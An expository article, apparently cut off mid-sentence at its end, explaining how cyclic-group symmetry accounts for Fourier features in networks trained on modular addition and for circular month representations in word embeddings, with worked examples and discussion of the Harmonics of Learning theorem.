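# Cyclic group symmetry as an explanation of Fourier features in neural networks

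## Modular addition, the cyclic group and its Fourier modes

Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock. One adds two numbers as usual and subtracts p if the total is p or more, so 3 + 6 gives 2 when p is 7. It is a standard test case for researchers who study what a neural network learns as well as how often it is right. Every possible example can be listed, and networks that master the task develop an odd but very regular pattern in their weights, which start out random and end up tracing sine and cosine waves even though the training data contains nothing about waves.

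Researchers call these waves Fourier features, and one explanation for them is symmetry. Rotating the clock face doesn't change the sums in any essential way, and a classical mathematical result links anything with this symmetry to exactly these waves. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) lists several other explanations alongside symmetry: a tendency of gradient descent towards large margins (wide gaps between the score of the right answer and the best wrong one), a bias towards simple solutions, and an account based on averaged products of gradients. These explanations may be compatible. Judging how much symmetry explains requires exact definitions of the task, the group and the symmetry.

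### The task and the network

The numbers 0 to p−1 form the cyclic group Z_p under addition modulo p. Each training example is a pair of these numbers, a and b, with the label a+b mod p, and there are p² possible pairs. The network receives a as a one-hot vector, with a 1 in position a and 0 everywhere else. In this encoding, 3 is no closer to 4 than to 60, so any circular order inside the network must come from the sums it is trained on.

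Most of the theory concerns a network with two layers of weights, whose score for the answer c is

f_c(a, b) = Σ_i w_i(c) · σ(u_i(a) + v_i(b))

The sum runs over the hidden neurons. Neuron i has one number for the first input, u_i(a), and one for the second, v_i(b). It adds them, applies a fixed nonlinear function σ, and multiplies the result by w_i(c) to get its contribution to the score of each c. Theorists often use the square for σ, while experimenters often use ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. The network's answer is the c with the highest score. Each neuron is therefore described by three lists of p numbers, u_i, v_i and w_i, which are functions on Z_p and can be plotted.

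Two papers reported these waves in January 2023. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) analysed a small one-layer transformer (the architecture behind language models) that had learned addition modulo 113 from 30 per cent of the pairs. They applied a Fourier transform to the matrix that turns each one-hot vector into 128 numbers. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies had any noticeable size, and the later parts of the network used five of them (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). In 433 of the 512 neurons, a single frequency accounted for more than 85 per cent of the variance. Removing the five frequencies from the network's scores reduced performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it. Four more runs from other random starts each ended with three or four frequencies, and the frequencies differed from run to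 run.

Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, used the two-layer network with σ(x) = x² and first wrote down weights that solve the task. In each neuron of this solution, u, v and w are cosines of one shared frequency, with phases (offsets) φ₁, φ₂ and φ₃ that are random except that φ₁ + φ₂ = φ₃. Training with plain gradient descent, with no penalty on the size of the weights, then produced nearly the same solution. In the trained networks, φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃ clustered tightly around zero, though some noise remained in the weights.

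He, Wang and colleagues (2026) give a cleaner example in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*. They trained a network with 512 ReLU neurons on all 529 input pairs for p = 23. Each neuron had a single frequency, and together they covered all 11 frequencies. The network applies the same weights to both inputs, so u_i = v_i, and Gromov's rule simplifies to the output phase being twice the input phase.

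### Fourier modes as representations

A group is a set with a rule for combining two elements into a third. The rule must be associative, one element (the neutral element) must leave all others unchanged, and each element must have an inverse that undoes it. In Z_p the rule is addition modulo p, the neutral element is 0 and the inverse of a is p−a. The order of addition doesn't matter, so the group is commutative.

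A representation assigns a matrix ρ(a) to each group element a so that combining elements corresponds to multiplying their matrices, ρ(a+b) = ρ(a)ρ(b). The matrices here are unitary, meaning they preserve lengths. A representation is irreducible (an irrep) if its matrices share no invariant subspace other than zero and the whole space, and every other representation is a direct sum of irreps. Z_p is easy to work with because it is commutative. As Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) recall in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, every irrep of a commutative group has dimension one, so each matrix is a single complex number of modulus 1. Non-commutative groups also have irreps of higher dimension.

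Finding all the irreps of Z_p takes a few lines. Let z = ρ(1). The number a is 1 added to itself a times, so ρ(a) = zᵃ. Adding 1 to itself p times leads back to 0, so zᵖ = 1. Only p complex numbers satisfy that equation, namely exp(2πik/p) for k = 0, 1, …, p−1. Z_p therefore has exactly p irreps,

χ_k(a) = exp(2πika/p)

The irreps of Z_p are its Fourier modes. As a function of a, χ_k is the Fourier mode of frequency k, and its value goes around the unit circle k times as a runs once through Z_p.

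The case p = 7, k = 2 shows how the mode turns addition modulo 7 into multiplication. The mode sends 3 to 6/7 of a turn around the circle, and 6 to 12/7 of a turn, which is the same point as 5/7. Multiplying two complex numbers of modulus 1 adds their angles, and 6/7 + 5/7 = 11/7, or 4/7 of a turn after dropping a full circle. The mode also sends 3 + 6 to 4/7 of a turn, since 3 + 6 is 2 modulo 7. Numerically, (0.623 − 0.782i) · (−0.223 − 0.975i) ≈ −0.901 − 0.434i, which is exp(2πi·4/7).

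The discrete Fourier transform measures how much of each mode a function on Z_p contains:

f̂(k) = Σ_a f(a) · exp(−2πika/p), with f(a) = (1/p) · Σ_k f̂(k) · exp(2πika/p)

The right-hand formula holds for every function on Z_p, even a list of p random numbers, so any network's weights can be written as a sum of Fourier modes. The discovery is that trained networks need so few of them. Gromov notes that random weights have coefficients of roughly equal size at all frequencies, whereas after training each neuron's weights are concentrated almost entirely at one frequency.

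### Matrices that commute with shifts

Let S be the matrix that shifts the entries of a vector by one place, so that (Sx)_j = x_{j−1}, with indices modulo p. Suppose a matrix M commutes with S, so that SM = MS. Then M = SMS⁻¹, and comparing entries gives M_{j,l} = M_{j−1,l−1}. M_{j,l} therefore depends only on the difference j−l and can be written as m_{j−l}. Each row of M is the row above it shifted by one place, which is the definition of a circulant matrix. Every step also holds in reverse, so the circulant matrices are exactly those that commute with shifts. *Discovering Transforms* (Bamieh, 2018) derives the discrete Fourier transform from this lemma.

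Now let M act on a Fourier mode. With d = j−l,

(Mχ_k)(j) = Σ_l m_{j−l} · exp(2πikl/p) = exp(2πikj/p) · Σ_d m_d · exp(−2πikd/p) = m̂(k) · χ_k(j)

Multiplying a Fourier mode by the circulant matrix M only scales it, so the mode is an eigenvector of M. The Fourier transform of M's first column gives its eigenvalue. The entries of M affect only the eigenvalues, so the same p modes diagonalize every circulant matrix. The symmetry explanation is appealing because showing that a matrix commutes with shifts is enough to show that the Fourier modes diagonalize it.

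A five-by-five example:

```
2 1 0 0 1
1 2 1 0 0
0 1 2 1 0
0 0 1 2 1
1 0 0 1 2
```

The first column is (2, 1, 0, 0, 1), so the eigenvalue of frequency k is 2 + exp(−2πik/5) + exp(−8πik/5), which equals 2 + 2cos(2πk/5). This gives 4 for k = 0, 2.618 for k = 1 and 4, and 0.382 for k = 2 and 3. We can check the eigenvalue for k = 1 by hand using the cosine wave of frequency 1, whose values are (1, 0.309, −0.809, −0.809, 0.309). Multiplying the top row of the matrix by this wave gives 2 + 0.309 + 0.309 = 2.618, which is 2.618 times 1, and the second row gives 1 + 0.618 − 0.809 = 0.809, which is 2.618 times 0.309.

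The eigenvalues in the example come in equal pairs because, for any p, the modes of frequency k and p−k are complex conjugates. Network weights are real, so it helps to describe each pair using the real functions cos(2πka/p) and sin(2πka/p), which span the same plane. For odd p, there are (p−1)/2 such planes plus the constant function, giving 56 frequencies for p = 113 and 11 for p = 23. A real function within one plane is a single wave, r·cos(2πka/p + θ), with amplitude r and phase θ.

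When a real circulant matrix is also symmetric about its diagonal, as the example is, it scales the whole plane of frequency k by one factor. Then cos(2πka/p + θ) is an eigenvector for every θ, so no phase is preferred. Without that symmetry, the matrix may also rotate the plane. The shift S, for example, rotates it by 2πk/p. Hwang, Bae and Lee (2026) derive these scaled rotations in *Prime Fourier Embeddings* from Schur's lemma, which describes the matrices that commute with an irrep.

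Different frequencies can also share an eigenvalue, which allows much more freedom in the choice of eigenvectors. For example, the identity matrix is circulant and every nonzero vector is an eigenvector of it, so any basis diagonalizes it, including the Fourier modes.

### What the task's symmetry is

Shift a by s and b by t. The label moves from a+b to a+b+s+t, so it shifts by s+t. The task is therefore equivariant under

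(a, b) → (a+s, b+t), with the label going from c to c+s+t,

for any s and t: when the inputs move, the right answer moves along with them by a known amount. With p = 7, shifting the pair (3, 6) by 1 and 4 gives (4, 3), whose sum is 0, and the old answer 2 shifted by 5 is also 0.

Invariance is the stricter property that the answer does not change. Among these shifts, it holds only when s+t is 0 modulo p, that is, under (a, b) → (a+s, b−s). With s = 1, the pair (3, 6) becomes (4, 5) and the sum is still 2 modulo 7. Shifting both inputs by the same nonzero amount g does change the answer, by 2g, as Ông and Bökman (2026) write out in *Inherent Trade-offs when Enforcing Correct Data Symmetries in Multi-head Self-attention*. Modular addition is therefore only loosely "invariant under cyclic shifts", as it is often described.

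For a fixed answer c, the table with a 1 wherever a+b = c (mod p) and a 0 elsewhere is unchanged when its rows and columns shift by the same amount in opposite directions. It is not circulant, because each row is the row above shifted one place to the left, whereas in a circulant matrix the shift is to the right. Replacing b with −b makes it circulant. Without that replacement, the table maps the Fourier mode of frequency k to a multiple of the mode of frequency p−k, which still lies in the plane spanned by the cosine and sine of frequency k.

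### The argument from symmetry

Laid out in steps, the explanation of Fourier features by symmetry runs as follows.

1. The task is equivariant under shifts of its inputs.
2. The training set-up treats all p numbers alike. The encoding, the random start, any penalty on the weights and the choice of training pairs favour no number over another.
3. So some matrix built from the trained weights commutes with shifts.
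4. A matrix that commutes with shifts has the Fourier modes as eigenvectors.
5. So the weights are Fourier modes.

Steps 1 and 4 are theorems with short proofs. Whether step 2 holds depends on the experiment. One-hot vectors and the usual random initializations satisfy it, as does a training set that contains every pair, like that of He and colleagues. The 30 per cent sample used by Nanda and colleagues does not strictly satisfy it, because a shift carries many training pairs to pairs outside the sample, but the waves still appeared.

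Step 3 does not follow from the steps before it, because a network can solve a symmetric task without being symmetric. For example, multiplying all of a network's scores for the single pair (0, 0) by ten leaves every answer unchanged, but the scores no longer shift along with the inputs. Symmetry of the set-up guarantees only that shifting a solution gives another, equally likely solution. Let W be the matrix with one row u_i per neuron. The Gram matrix WᵀW, whose entry for the numbers a and a′ is Σ_i u_i(a)·u_i(a′), is therefore circulant when averaged over all random starts, but any one trained network may depart from this average. Hwang and colleagues leave open why gradient descent should settle on an equivariant solution when it could break the symmetry. Ông and Bökman found attention heads arranged in a regular orbit in a network for addition modulo 24, but they had trained it under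 an added pressure towards equivariance.

An individual neuron could not satisfy step 3, because only constant vectors stay the same under every shift, and shifting a cosine wave changes its phase. If a trained network is symmetric under shifts, the symmetry has to appear in a quantity that combines many neurons, which is why the Gram matrix keeps coming up.

The gap between steps 4 and 5 is easier to overlook. The five-by-five matrix above is the Gram matrix of a layer with five neurons whose weights are (1, 1, 0, 0, 0) and its four shifted copies. None of these neurons is a wave, since each responds to only two neighbouring numbers. But five other neurons have exactly the same Gram matrix: a constant one with weight 0.894, a cosine and a sine of frequency 1 with amplitude 1.023, and a cosine and a sine of frequency 2 with amplitude 0.391. The two layers therefore can't be told apart from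 the Gram matrix alone. More generally, any list of weights together with all its shifted copies gives a layer with a circulant Gram matrix. Even an untrained layer comes close, since the Gram matrix of many independent random neurons approaches a multiple of the identity. Step 5 therefore needs a further cause that makes each neuron a wave rather than a bump. Candidates include the norm that training keeps small, the activation function and the dynamics of gradient descent.

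The symmetry can also sit somewhere other than in a task. Storan and colleagues separate networks that train on a group operation from models that train on ordinary text whose statistics happen to be symmetric. In either setting one can put the same four questions to a proposed explanation:

1. Is some matrix built from the weights circulant?
2. Does each neuron hold a single frequency?
3. Which frequencies appear, and how many?
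4. How are the phases related?

The bump example shows that answering yes to the question about the matrix does not answer the question about the neuron. Shift symmetry also does not determine which frequencies a network uses, or how many. A shift multiplies each mode by a number and never turns one frequency into another, so it cannot favour frequency 14 over 15, or five frequencies over fifty-six. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that networks with different architectures use very different numbers of frequencies.

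If a neuron of frequency k has phases φ₁, φ₂ and φ₃ in u, v and w, then shifting its weights by s, t and s+t, as the task allows, lowers those phases by 2πks/p, 2πkt/p and 2πk(s+t)/p. Since each phase changes, symmetry cannot single out a value for any one of them, and we should expect the phases to vary across neurons. The combination φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃ does not change, so symmetry allows it to have a fixed value but does not determine that value. Gromov measured a value of zero, which comes from the requirement that the scores peak at the right answer.

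## Why month names lie on a circle in word embeddings

Language models represent each word as a list of numbers. When researchers plot these lists for the twelve months, the months lie on a circle in calendar order, although nobody trained the models to add months. The circle comes from ordinary text, where January appears near February more often than near July. A theorem shows that if the data are symmetric under shifts, so is the Gram matrix, which contains the inner products between the words' lists. The symmetry argument therefore doesn't have to assume that training preserved the symmetry, as it does for modular addition.

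### Embeddings as eigenvectors

A word embedding assigns a vector of d numbers to each word in a vocabulary. The algorithm word2vec, from 2013, reads through a text and adjusts the vectors so that two words have a large inner product if they often occur close together, and a small one if they don't. Let P_i be the frequency of word i, and P_ij the probability of finding i and j in the same window of text. If the words occurred independently, P_ij would equal P_iP_j. Levy and Goldberg showed in 2014 that the best inner product for a pair is log(P_ij/(P_iP_j)), the pointwise mutual information, if d is large enough. In practice d is far smaller than the vocabulary, so the inner products can't match this value for every pair, and it was unclear which approximation training would find.

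Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, solved this for a close relative of word2vec. They replaced the loss with its fourth-order Taylor approximation around zero weights, and weighted the word pairs so that errors on all pairs count equally. Completing the square then gives

L(W) = (g/4) · ‖WᵀW − M*‖² + constant, with M*_ij = (P_ij − P_iP_j) / (½(P_ij + P_iP_j))

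Here g is a constant, and W has one column per word and one row per coordinate, so WᵀW is again the Gram matrix, with coordinates in place of neurons. Each entry of M* lies between −2 and 2. It is 0 for independent words and positive for words that occur together more often than they would by chance. When the words are nearly independent, the entry is close to their pointwise mutual information.

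By a standard theorem on low-rank approximation, the minimum consists of the d eigenvectors of M* with the largest eigenvalues, each multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue, provided these eigenvalues are not negative. Gradient flow from small random weights learns the eigenvectors one after another, in order of decreasing eigenvalue. The time to learn an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ is about (1/λ)·ln(λ/s²), where s² is the initial variance in its direction. On two billion words of Wikipedia, the simplified model closely matched word2vec in training curves, learned directions and benchmark scores.

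### From the calendar to the circle

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, apply this result to words with a natural order. Number the months from 0 to 11, and let d now stand for the distance between two months by the shorter way round the year. The assumption is that P_ij = P_iP_j·r(d) for some function r. Dividing the top and bottom of M*_ij by P_iP_j gives

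M*_ij = 2(r(d) − 1)/(r(d) + 1) = C(d)

The overall frequencies of the months have cancelled, so it doesn't matter if writers mention some months more than others. The function C is the kernel. Since the entry depends only on distance, the 12-by-12 block of M* for the months is circulant, and the Fourier modes of Z_12 are its eigenvectors. The eigenvalue of frequency k is the Fourier transform of the kernel,

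λ_k = Σ_d C(d) · cos(2πkd/12), with d running from 0 to 11 and C(12−d) = C(d)

The months are only twelve of the many thousands of words in M*, however, and an eigenvector of a whole matrix need not contain an eigenvector of a block inside it. To get around this, the simplified form of the theorem (Proposition 1 in the paper) assumes that M* has no negative eigenvalues and that the embedding dimension is at least the rank of M*. Then WᵀW equals M* exactly, including the block for the months. The last step is principal component analysis of the twelve month vectors, which subtracts their mean and finds the perpendicular directions along which they vary most. Subtracting the mean removes the constant mode. Month m then has the coordinates

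√(λ_k/6) · cos(2πkm/12) and √(λ_k/6) · sin(2πkm/12) for k = 1, …, 5

and one more, √(λ_6/12)·(−1)^m, which alternates from month to month. The plane of frequency 1 contains the familiar circle, with a step of 30 degrees per month. In the plane of frequency 2 the step is 60 degrees, so the year goes round twice and January lands on July.

Karkada and colleagues found that the kernel in real text falls off roughly exponentially with distance. Suppose that it halves with each month, and add up all the ways round the year, since a mention of January near April may refer to the January before or the one after. The eigenvalue is then

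λ_k = 0.75 / (1.25 − cos(πk/6))

For k = 1 to 6 this gives 1.95, 1.00, 0.60, 0.43, 0.35 and 0.33. The circle of frequency 1 has radius 0.57 and accounts for 43 per cent of the variance among the months, while the circle of frequency 2 has radius 0.41 and accounts for 22 per cent. In a plot of the first three components, the height of the main circle follows a wave of frequency 2. It rises and falls twice per turn, which makes the saddle shape that researchers call a Pringle.

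Slow waves are the strongest because this kernel falls off smoothly, and a different kernel with the same symmetry could rank the waves differently. The ranking matters when the embedding dimension is small, because a model with d dimensions keeps only the d strongest patterns in the whole vocabulary. The month waves are ranked alongside patterns from geography, grammatical number and everything else that affects which words appear together, and with this kernel the fast month waves drop out first.

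### Waves along principal components

The loss depends on W only through WᵀW, so rotating all the word vectors together leaves it unchanged. A typical coordinate of the embedding is therefore a mixture of all the waves the embedding retains, rather than a single wave. Computing the principal components recovers the pure waves. The same calculation would also find waves in the earlier layer of bump-shaped neurons, so the circle of months doesn't explain why each neuron in modular addition has a single frequency.

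The same distinction between single neurons and the Gram matrix appears in an older result on linear networks. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) studies linear networks with one hidden layer that learn to predict the features of an item. In one of its artificial datasets, the items sit on a ring and neighbours tend to share features. The covariance matrix between items is then circulant, and the network learns Fourier modes. A mode of strength s takes a time proportional to (1/s)·ln(s/ε) to learn from a small initial size ε, so the network learns the low-frequency modes first because they are stronger.

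Saxe and colleagues also compared networks that had learned the same task from different random starts. When the initial weights were small, individual neurons differed between networks but the similarities between items were nearly identical. Networks with large initial weights differed even in these similarities, although they computed the same outputs. In these networks, the data determine the Gram matrix only if the weights are as small as the task allows.

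Standard word2vec has similar freedom because it trains one set of vectors for words and another for their contexts. Multiplying one set by an invertible matrix and the other by the matching inverse leaves all predictions unchanged but can distort the circle into an ellipse. Karkada and colleagues rule this out by initializing the two sets as rotated copies of each other.

### How symmetric real text is

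The theorem needs exact symmetry, which no real text has. Storan and colleagues measured how close 17 million words of Wikipedia come to it. They replaced each entry in the month block of M* with the average over all pairs of months the same distance apart. These averages explained 87 per cent of the variance in the original entries.

If the symmetry were exact, the eigenvalues would also come in equal pairs. The measured values were 2.17 and 1.59 for frequency 1, and 0.88 and 0.76 for frequency 2. The median step between neighbouring months was 31 degrees in the first plane and 66 degrees in the second, compared with theoretical values of 30 and 60. Storan and colleagues rotated the predictions to line up with each plane, then compared the predicted and measured positions of each month over the first four components. The average cosine of the angle between them was 0.96, compared with 0.35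 when they shuffled the month labels.

This is a weaker test of learning than it may seem, because the "measured" embeddings are eigenvectors of M*, computed directly without gradient descent, and the prediction uses a kernel averaged from the same M*. The cosine therefore shows that small departures from symmetry in the text distort the circle only slightly. The evidence that training finds these eigenvectors comes from the 2025 paper by Karkada and colleagues.

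May breaks the symmetry badly because "may" is also a verb. It occurred 19,115 times in the text, about six times as often as any other month. Storan and colleagues kept only the 3,129 occurrences that looked like dates, which raised the cosine from 0.90 to 0.96. Karkada and colleagues (2026) left May out when computing the principal components of their word embeddings.

The embeddings in the larger test also came from diagonalizing M*, this time for 2.72 billion words of Wikipedia with a vocabulary of 25,000. The months formed the predicted circle. When each date, such as "January 1", was treated as a single word, the 365 dates traced the predicted curves for several pairs of frequencies. The assumption about eigenvalues fails in this text, since M* has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. A more general version of the theorem allows for this by assuming that the positive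 and negative parts of M* are each symmetric under shifts. The predictions used the simpler version, which still gives the right frequencies and relative amplitudes, but usually the wrong overall scale.

The years from 1700 to 2020 don't wrap around, so their block of M* is not circulant even if co-occurrence depends only on distance. Karkada and colleagues still derived waves for an exponential kernel, whose periods don't fit a whole number of times into the interval. The embeddings matched these waves except for kinks at the two world wars. Fourier-like features can therefore arise without cyclic symmetry, although this proof relies on special properties of the exponential function.

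### Deleting the month pairs

The circle does not come only from months appearing near other months. Karkada and colleagues describe their test as removing every sentence in which two months co-occur. In the calculation, they set all 144 entries of the month block of M* to zero, the value for independent words, and kept the rest of M*. Embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still placed the months on a circle in the right order, and their inner products came close to the deleted co-occurrence values.

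Proposition 1 can't explain this, because it derives the circle from the deleted entries. Karkada and colleagues point to the rest of the vocabulary. "Ski" appears more often near December than near August, while "beach" and "hurricane" do the reverse. Their model gives every seasonal word i a favourite time of year t_i, and makes its probability at time t equal to P_i·(1 + g(t − t_i)), where g is a symmetric bump with mean zero. If two words depend on each other only through the season, averaging over the year gives

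P_ij = P_iP_j · (1 + K(t_i − t_j)), where K(Δ) is the average of g(u)·g(u + Δ) over all u

Co-occurrence again depends only on the difference in time, but now this holds for every seasonal word. With N such words spread evenly over the year, the matrix of their mutual information is circulant, and its main eigenvalues grow in proportion to N. Deleting the 144 entries for pairs of months changes the matrix by a fixed amount, so the deletion matters less as N grows. Because many words share the seasonal pattern, its eigenvalues are among the largest, which explains how seasonal waves can survive in a small embedding.

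Two smaller tests support this account. With the month block still at zero, the twelve months and only ten seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the months. The number words from "one" to "seventeen", which have no season, did not recover the order.

### Chords, stars and large language models

Storan and colleagues extend the theorem to other groups, where the entries of the group's irreducible representations (irreps) replace the Fourier modes. Their musical example uses the 24 major and minor triads in 371 Bach chorales. Moving every chord up by the same number of semitones is a shift in Z_12. Adding inversion, a mirror operation that swaps major and minor, gives the dihedral group of symmetries of a regular 12-sided polygon.

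Averaging over the dihedral symmetry explained 82.2 per cent of the variance in the chord statistics with 19 free numbers. Averaging over shifts alone explained 83.0 per cent with 26, so adding the mirror symmetry reduced the explained variance by only 0.8 percentage points. None of 2,000 random relabelings of the chords scored close to the dihedral symmetry. The average cosine between predicted and measured chords was 0.98 in the leading plane and 0.80 in the third.

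The chords also show how the kernel determines which frequency is strongest. In the leading plane, one semitone is a step of 150 degrees. A fifth is seven semitones, or 1,050 degrees, which is 30 degrees short of three full turns. Chords a fifth apart are therefore neighbours, and the chords form the circle of fifths from music theory. Months and major chords have the same cyclic symmetry, but the strongest frequency is 1 for the months and 5 for the chords.

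The theorems cover word embeddings, and their extension to large language models is an empirical observation. Karkada and colleagues compared their predictions with the internal activations of Gemma 2 2B, a two-billion-parameter language model. The months lay on a similar circle, although the comparison was visual, with no numerical score. When the prompt was only the word "May", the model placed it away from the circle in every layer. When the prompt made clear that the word was a month, the distortion faded in the later layers, which can't happen in a word embedding because each word has one fixed vector.

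Storan and colleagues found that in ChordBERT, a small transformer trained on chord sequences, the leading plane matched the dihedral prediction at a cosine of 0.91. They also analysed activations that Berdnikov and Liokumovich had collected from seven language models for 188 stars and constellations. The theory predicts spherical harmonics, the counterpart of Fourier modes on a sphere, if only the angle between two objects in the sky matters. Five of the seven models showed these harmonics clearly, and in Mistral Large 2 the simplest three matched the true positions at a cosine of 0.92. GPT-OSS-120B showed little of the pattern.

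In both cases they estimated the kernel from the model's activations, which tests whether the activations are symmetric but does not show that the symmetry came from the training text. To look for the symmetry in text, they used four old stargazing guides, whose embeddings reached a cosine of 0.55, against 0.22 for shuffled objects. But they had picked those four from 24 astronomy books because co-occurrence in them followed distance in the sky, which favours agreement. The 17 million words of Wikipedia showed no such relation.

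### Why modular addition is different

The same approach can be applied to modular addition by treating each example as a three-word sentence consisting of a, b and their sum c. If the training set contains all p² pairs, then for any a and c, exactly one b completes the sentence, namely c−a modulo p. The probability of seeing a and c together is therefore 1/p², which is also the product of their separate probabilities. For example, when p = 7, the seven sentences that begin with 3 each end in a different answer. Knowing only a, or only b, therefore does not help predict c.

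Every entry of M* is then zero, so the embedding model has nothing to learn even though the symmetry is perfect. The average label is the same for every a and every b, so a linear network like those of Saxe and colleagues can do no better than give all answers equal scores. The pattern exists only in the three numbers together, so a network needs a nonlinearity to learn it.

For the months, the text determines the eigenvalues, so separate training runs on the same text should learn the same waves in the same order. In modular addition, however, Nanda and colleagues found that the frequencies differed from run to run. Pairwise statistics can't explain which frequencies those networks learn, or why they learn waves at all.

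## A theorem that invariance forces Fourier weights, and a network that escapes it

Pairwise statistics can't account for the waves in modular addition, so an explanation has to start elsewhere. In *Harmonics of Learning*, Marchetti, Hillar and colleagues (2023) start from the network's output. They prove that if a network of a certain kind gives the same output for every shifted copy of its input, then each neuron's weights form a single Fourier mode. Because the theorem is about individual neurons, it could explain why a neuron's weights form a wave rather than a bump, which a circulant Gram matrix doesn't explain.

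The abstract of a 2023 workshop talk, *Symmetry and Universality*, says that harmonics (the irreps of a group) are "guaranteed to emerge" in networks trained on tasks that require invariance, but the abstract of the conference version, *Harmonics of Learning* (2024), limits the result to "certain conditions". The usual networks for modular addition don't meet those conditions, and one can write down a network that has the full symmetry of the task but no waves.

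### The proof for one neuron

Consider a neuron whose input is a signal x, meaning a list of p numbers with one entry for each element of Z_p. The neuron has a complex weight W(a) for each a, and its output is

σ(Wx), with Wx = Σ_a W(a)·x_a

Here σ could be the squared modulus |z|². Suppose that shifting any signal by any number of places leaves the output unchanged. Then the weights must be a Fourier mode, for the following reasons.

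1. Shifting the signal has the same effect as shifting the weights the other way. When x moves by s places, the number x_a meets the weight W(a+s) instead of W(a), so Wx becomes Σ_a W(a+s)·x_a. Marchetti and colleagues call this the adjunction property. Because of it, invariance means that the weights W(a+s) and the weights W(a) compute the same function.
2. Two neurons that compute the same function, with weight vectors of the same length, differ only by a phase. If |Wx|² = |W′x|² for every x, then Wx and W′x are zero for the same signals. Those signals form a subspace with one dimension fewer than the whole space, which fixes the weights up to a complex factor, and equal lengths leave a factor of modulus 1. Shifting only reorders the weights, so their length doesn't change. For each s there is therefore a number c(s) of modulus 1 such that W(a+s) = c(s)·W(a) for every a.
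3. Shifting by s and then by t is the same as shifting by s+t. Unless all the weights are zero, this gives c(s+t) = c(s)·c(t), so c is an irrep of Z_p. The only irreps are exp(2πiks/p), and setting a = 0 gives W(s) = W(0)·exp(2πiks/p).

For p = 3, the weights W = (1, exp(2πi/3), exp(4πi/3)) and the signal x = (1, 2, 0) give the output |Wx|² = 1 + 4 + 4·cos(120°) = 3. The shifted signal (0, 1, 2) also gives 3. The bump-shaped weights (1, 1, 0) give 9 for the first signal and 1 for the second.

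The second step depends on σ. Marchetti and colleagues use the term "unitary symmetries" for the case where weights that compute the same function can differ only in this way. Their Proposition 14 proves this property for a single neuron if σ(z) differs from σ(0) for every nonzero z close to 0. The squared modulus and a sigmoid of |z| both meet this condition.

Invariance determines the shape of the weights but not their frequency k, which can be any integer from 0 to p−1. Marchetti and colleagues give the example of a logistic neuron that is invariant under a cyclic group. Their formula shows only k = 1, but the proof allows every frequency, including k = 0, where the weights are constant.

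The theorem also gives all the weights of a neuron the same modulus, which rules out waves that fade towards the edges. Marchetti and colleagues partly want to explain Gabor filters, which fade in this way and appear in the first layers of many image networks and in the visual cortex. They acknowledge that the theorem doesn't cover these filters, but suspect that it might if extended to groupoids, where only some pairs of elements can be combined.

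### From one neuron to the whole Fourier transform

The general statement, Theorem 10, covers every finite group G and several neurons at once. Neuron i has a square matrix W_i(g) for each group element g, which for Z_p is just a complex number. The theorem has three assumptions:

- the model has unitary symmetries;
- shifting the weights by any group element leaves the function unchanged;
- each W_i, as a linear map from signals to matrices, reaches every matrix of its size (for Z_p, the weights only have to be nonzero somewhere).

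Then W_i(g) = W_i′·ρ_i(g)†, where W_i′ is a fixed matrix, ρ_i is an irrep and † denotes the conjugate transpose.

Corollary 11 adds the assumption that W†W = |G|·I, where |G| is the number of group elements. W must then be the complete Fourier transform, up to a fixed factor in each neuron. For Z_p, the assumption means that there are p neurons with mutually orthogonal weights. Two neurons with the same frequency would have weights that are multiples of each other, and so not orthogonal. Each of the p frequencies must therefore appear exactly once. The full set of frequencies comes from orthogonality, since invariance alone would let all p neurons share one frequency. The transformer of Nanda and colleagues used five frequencies out of 56, so it was far from a complete Fourier transform.

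The idea goes back to Sanborn, Shewmake and colleagues (2022), in *Bispectral Neural Networks*. Their network has one layer of trainable complex weights, followed by fixed products of three terms:

β_ij(x) = W_ix · W_jx · the complex conjugate of (W_i⊙W_j)x

The symbol ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. If W_i and W_j are Fourier modes of frequencies i and j, then W_i⊙W_j is the mode of frequency i+j. A shift changes the phases of the three factors by amounts that cancel, so the product is invariant. These products (the bispectrum) determine a signal up to a shift because they keep the relative phases of its waves, which the simpler invariants |W_ix|² discard.

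Sanborn and colleagues trained this network on groups of signals, using only information about which signals were transformed copies of each other. The loss penalized differences between the outputs for such copies, as well as weights from which the signal couldn't be reconstructed. When they trained it on 100 natural image patches of 16 by 16 pixels, cyclically shifted in both directions, the weights became two-dimensional Fourier modes. In another test, they used random signals on each of the three commutative groups with eight elements and recovered the correct multiplication table from the weights every time. They conjectured that the Fourier solution was unique for this kind of network. *Harmonics of Learning*, which shares two authors with the earlier paper, proves that such networks have unitary symmetries for any number of factors in the products.

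### Reading a group off the weights

Multiplication tables can serve as a test because irreps turn the group operation into multiplication. Suppose each neuron is scaled to have weight 1 at the neutral element, and let W(g) be the list of all neurons' weights at g. Multiplying W(g) and W(h) entry by entry then gives W(gh). The table entry for g and h is found by looking for the element l whose list W(l) is nearest to this product.

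Marchetti and colleagues tried this with a network whose outputs are the separate numbers |W_ix|², or their matrix counterparts for a non-commutative group. Each training example was a random signal x together with a transformed copy y, without the group element that links them. The loss was

Σ ‖φ_i(W, x) − φ_i(W, y)‖² + η·‖|G|·I − WW†‖²

where φ_i is the output of neuron i and η is a constant. They recovered the right tables for the cyclic group C6, for C2×C2×C2 (three independent switches) and for D3, the non-commutative group of symmetries of a triangle. In runs with noise added to the copies, they still recovered the table most of the time up to a standard deviation of about 0.5, beyond which accuracy dropped quickly.

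The first term of this loss rewards invariance and the second rewards orthogonal weights, so training pushes directly towards both assumptions of Corollary 11. Each neuron also has its own output, so invariance applies to every neuron separately. For D3, the sizes of the weight matrices matched the sizes of the irreps from the start. The experiments show that gradient descent can reach the theorem's solution under these favourable conditions, but they are not evidence that a network trained to add would reach it.

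Trained networks are never exactly invariant, and Theorem 17 gives a tolerance. It considers pairs of weight settings whose outputs differ by no more than shifts actually change the output, and asks how far apart their weights can be after the best choice of phases. The table comes out right if this distance is below

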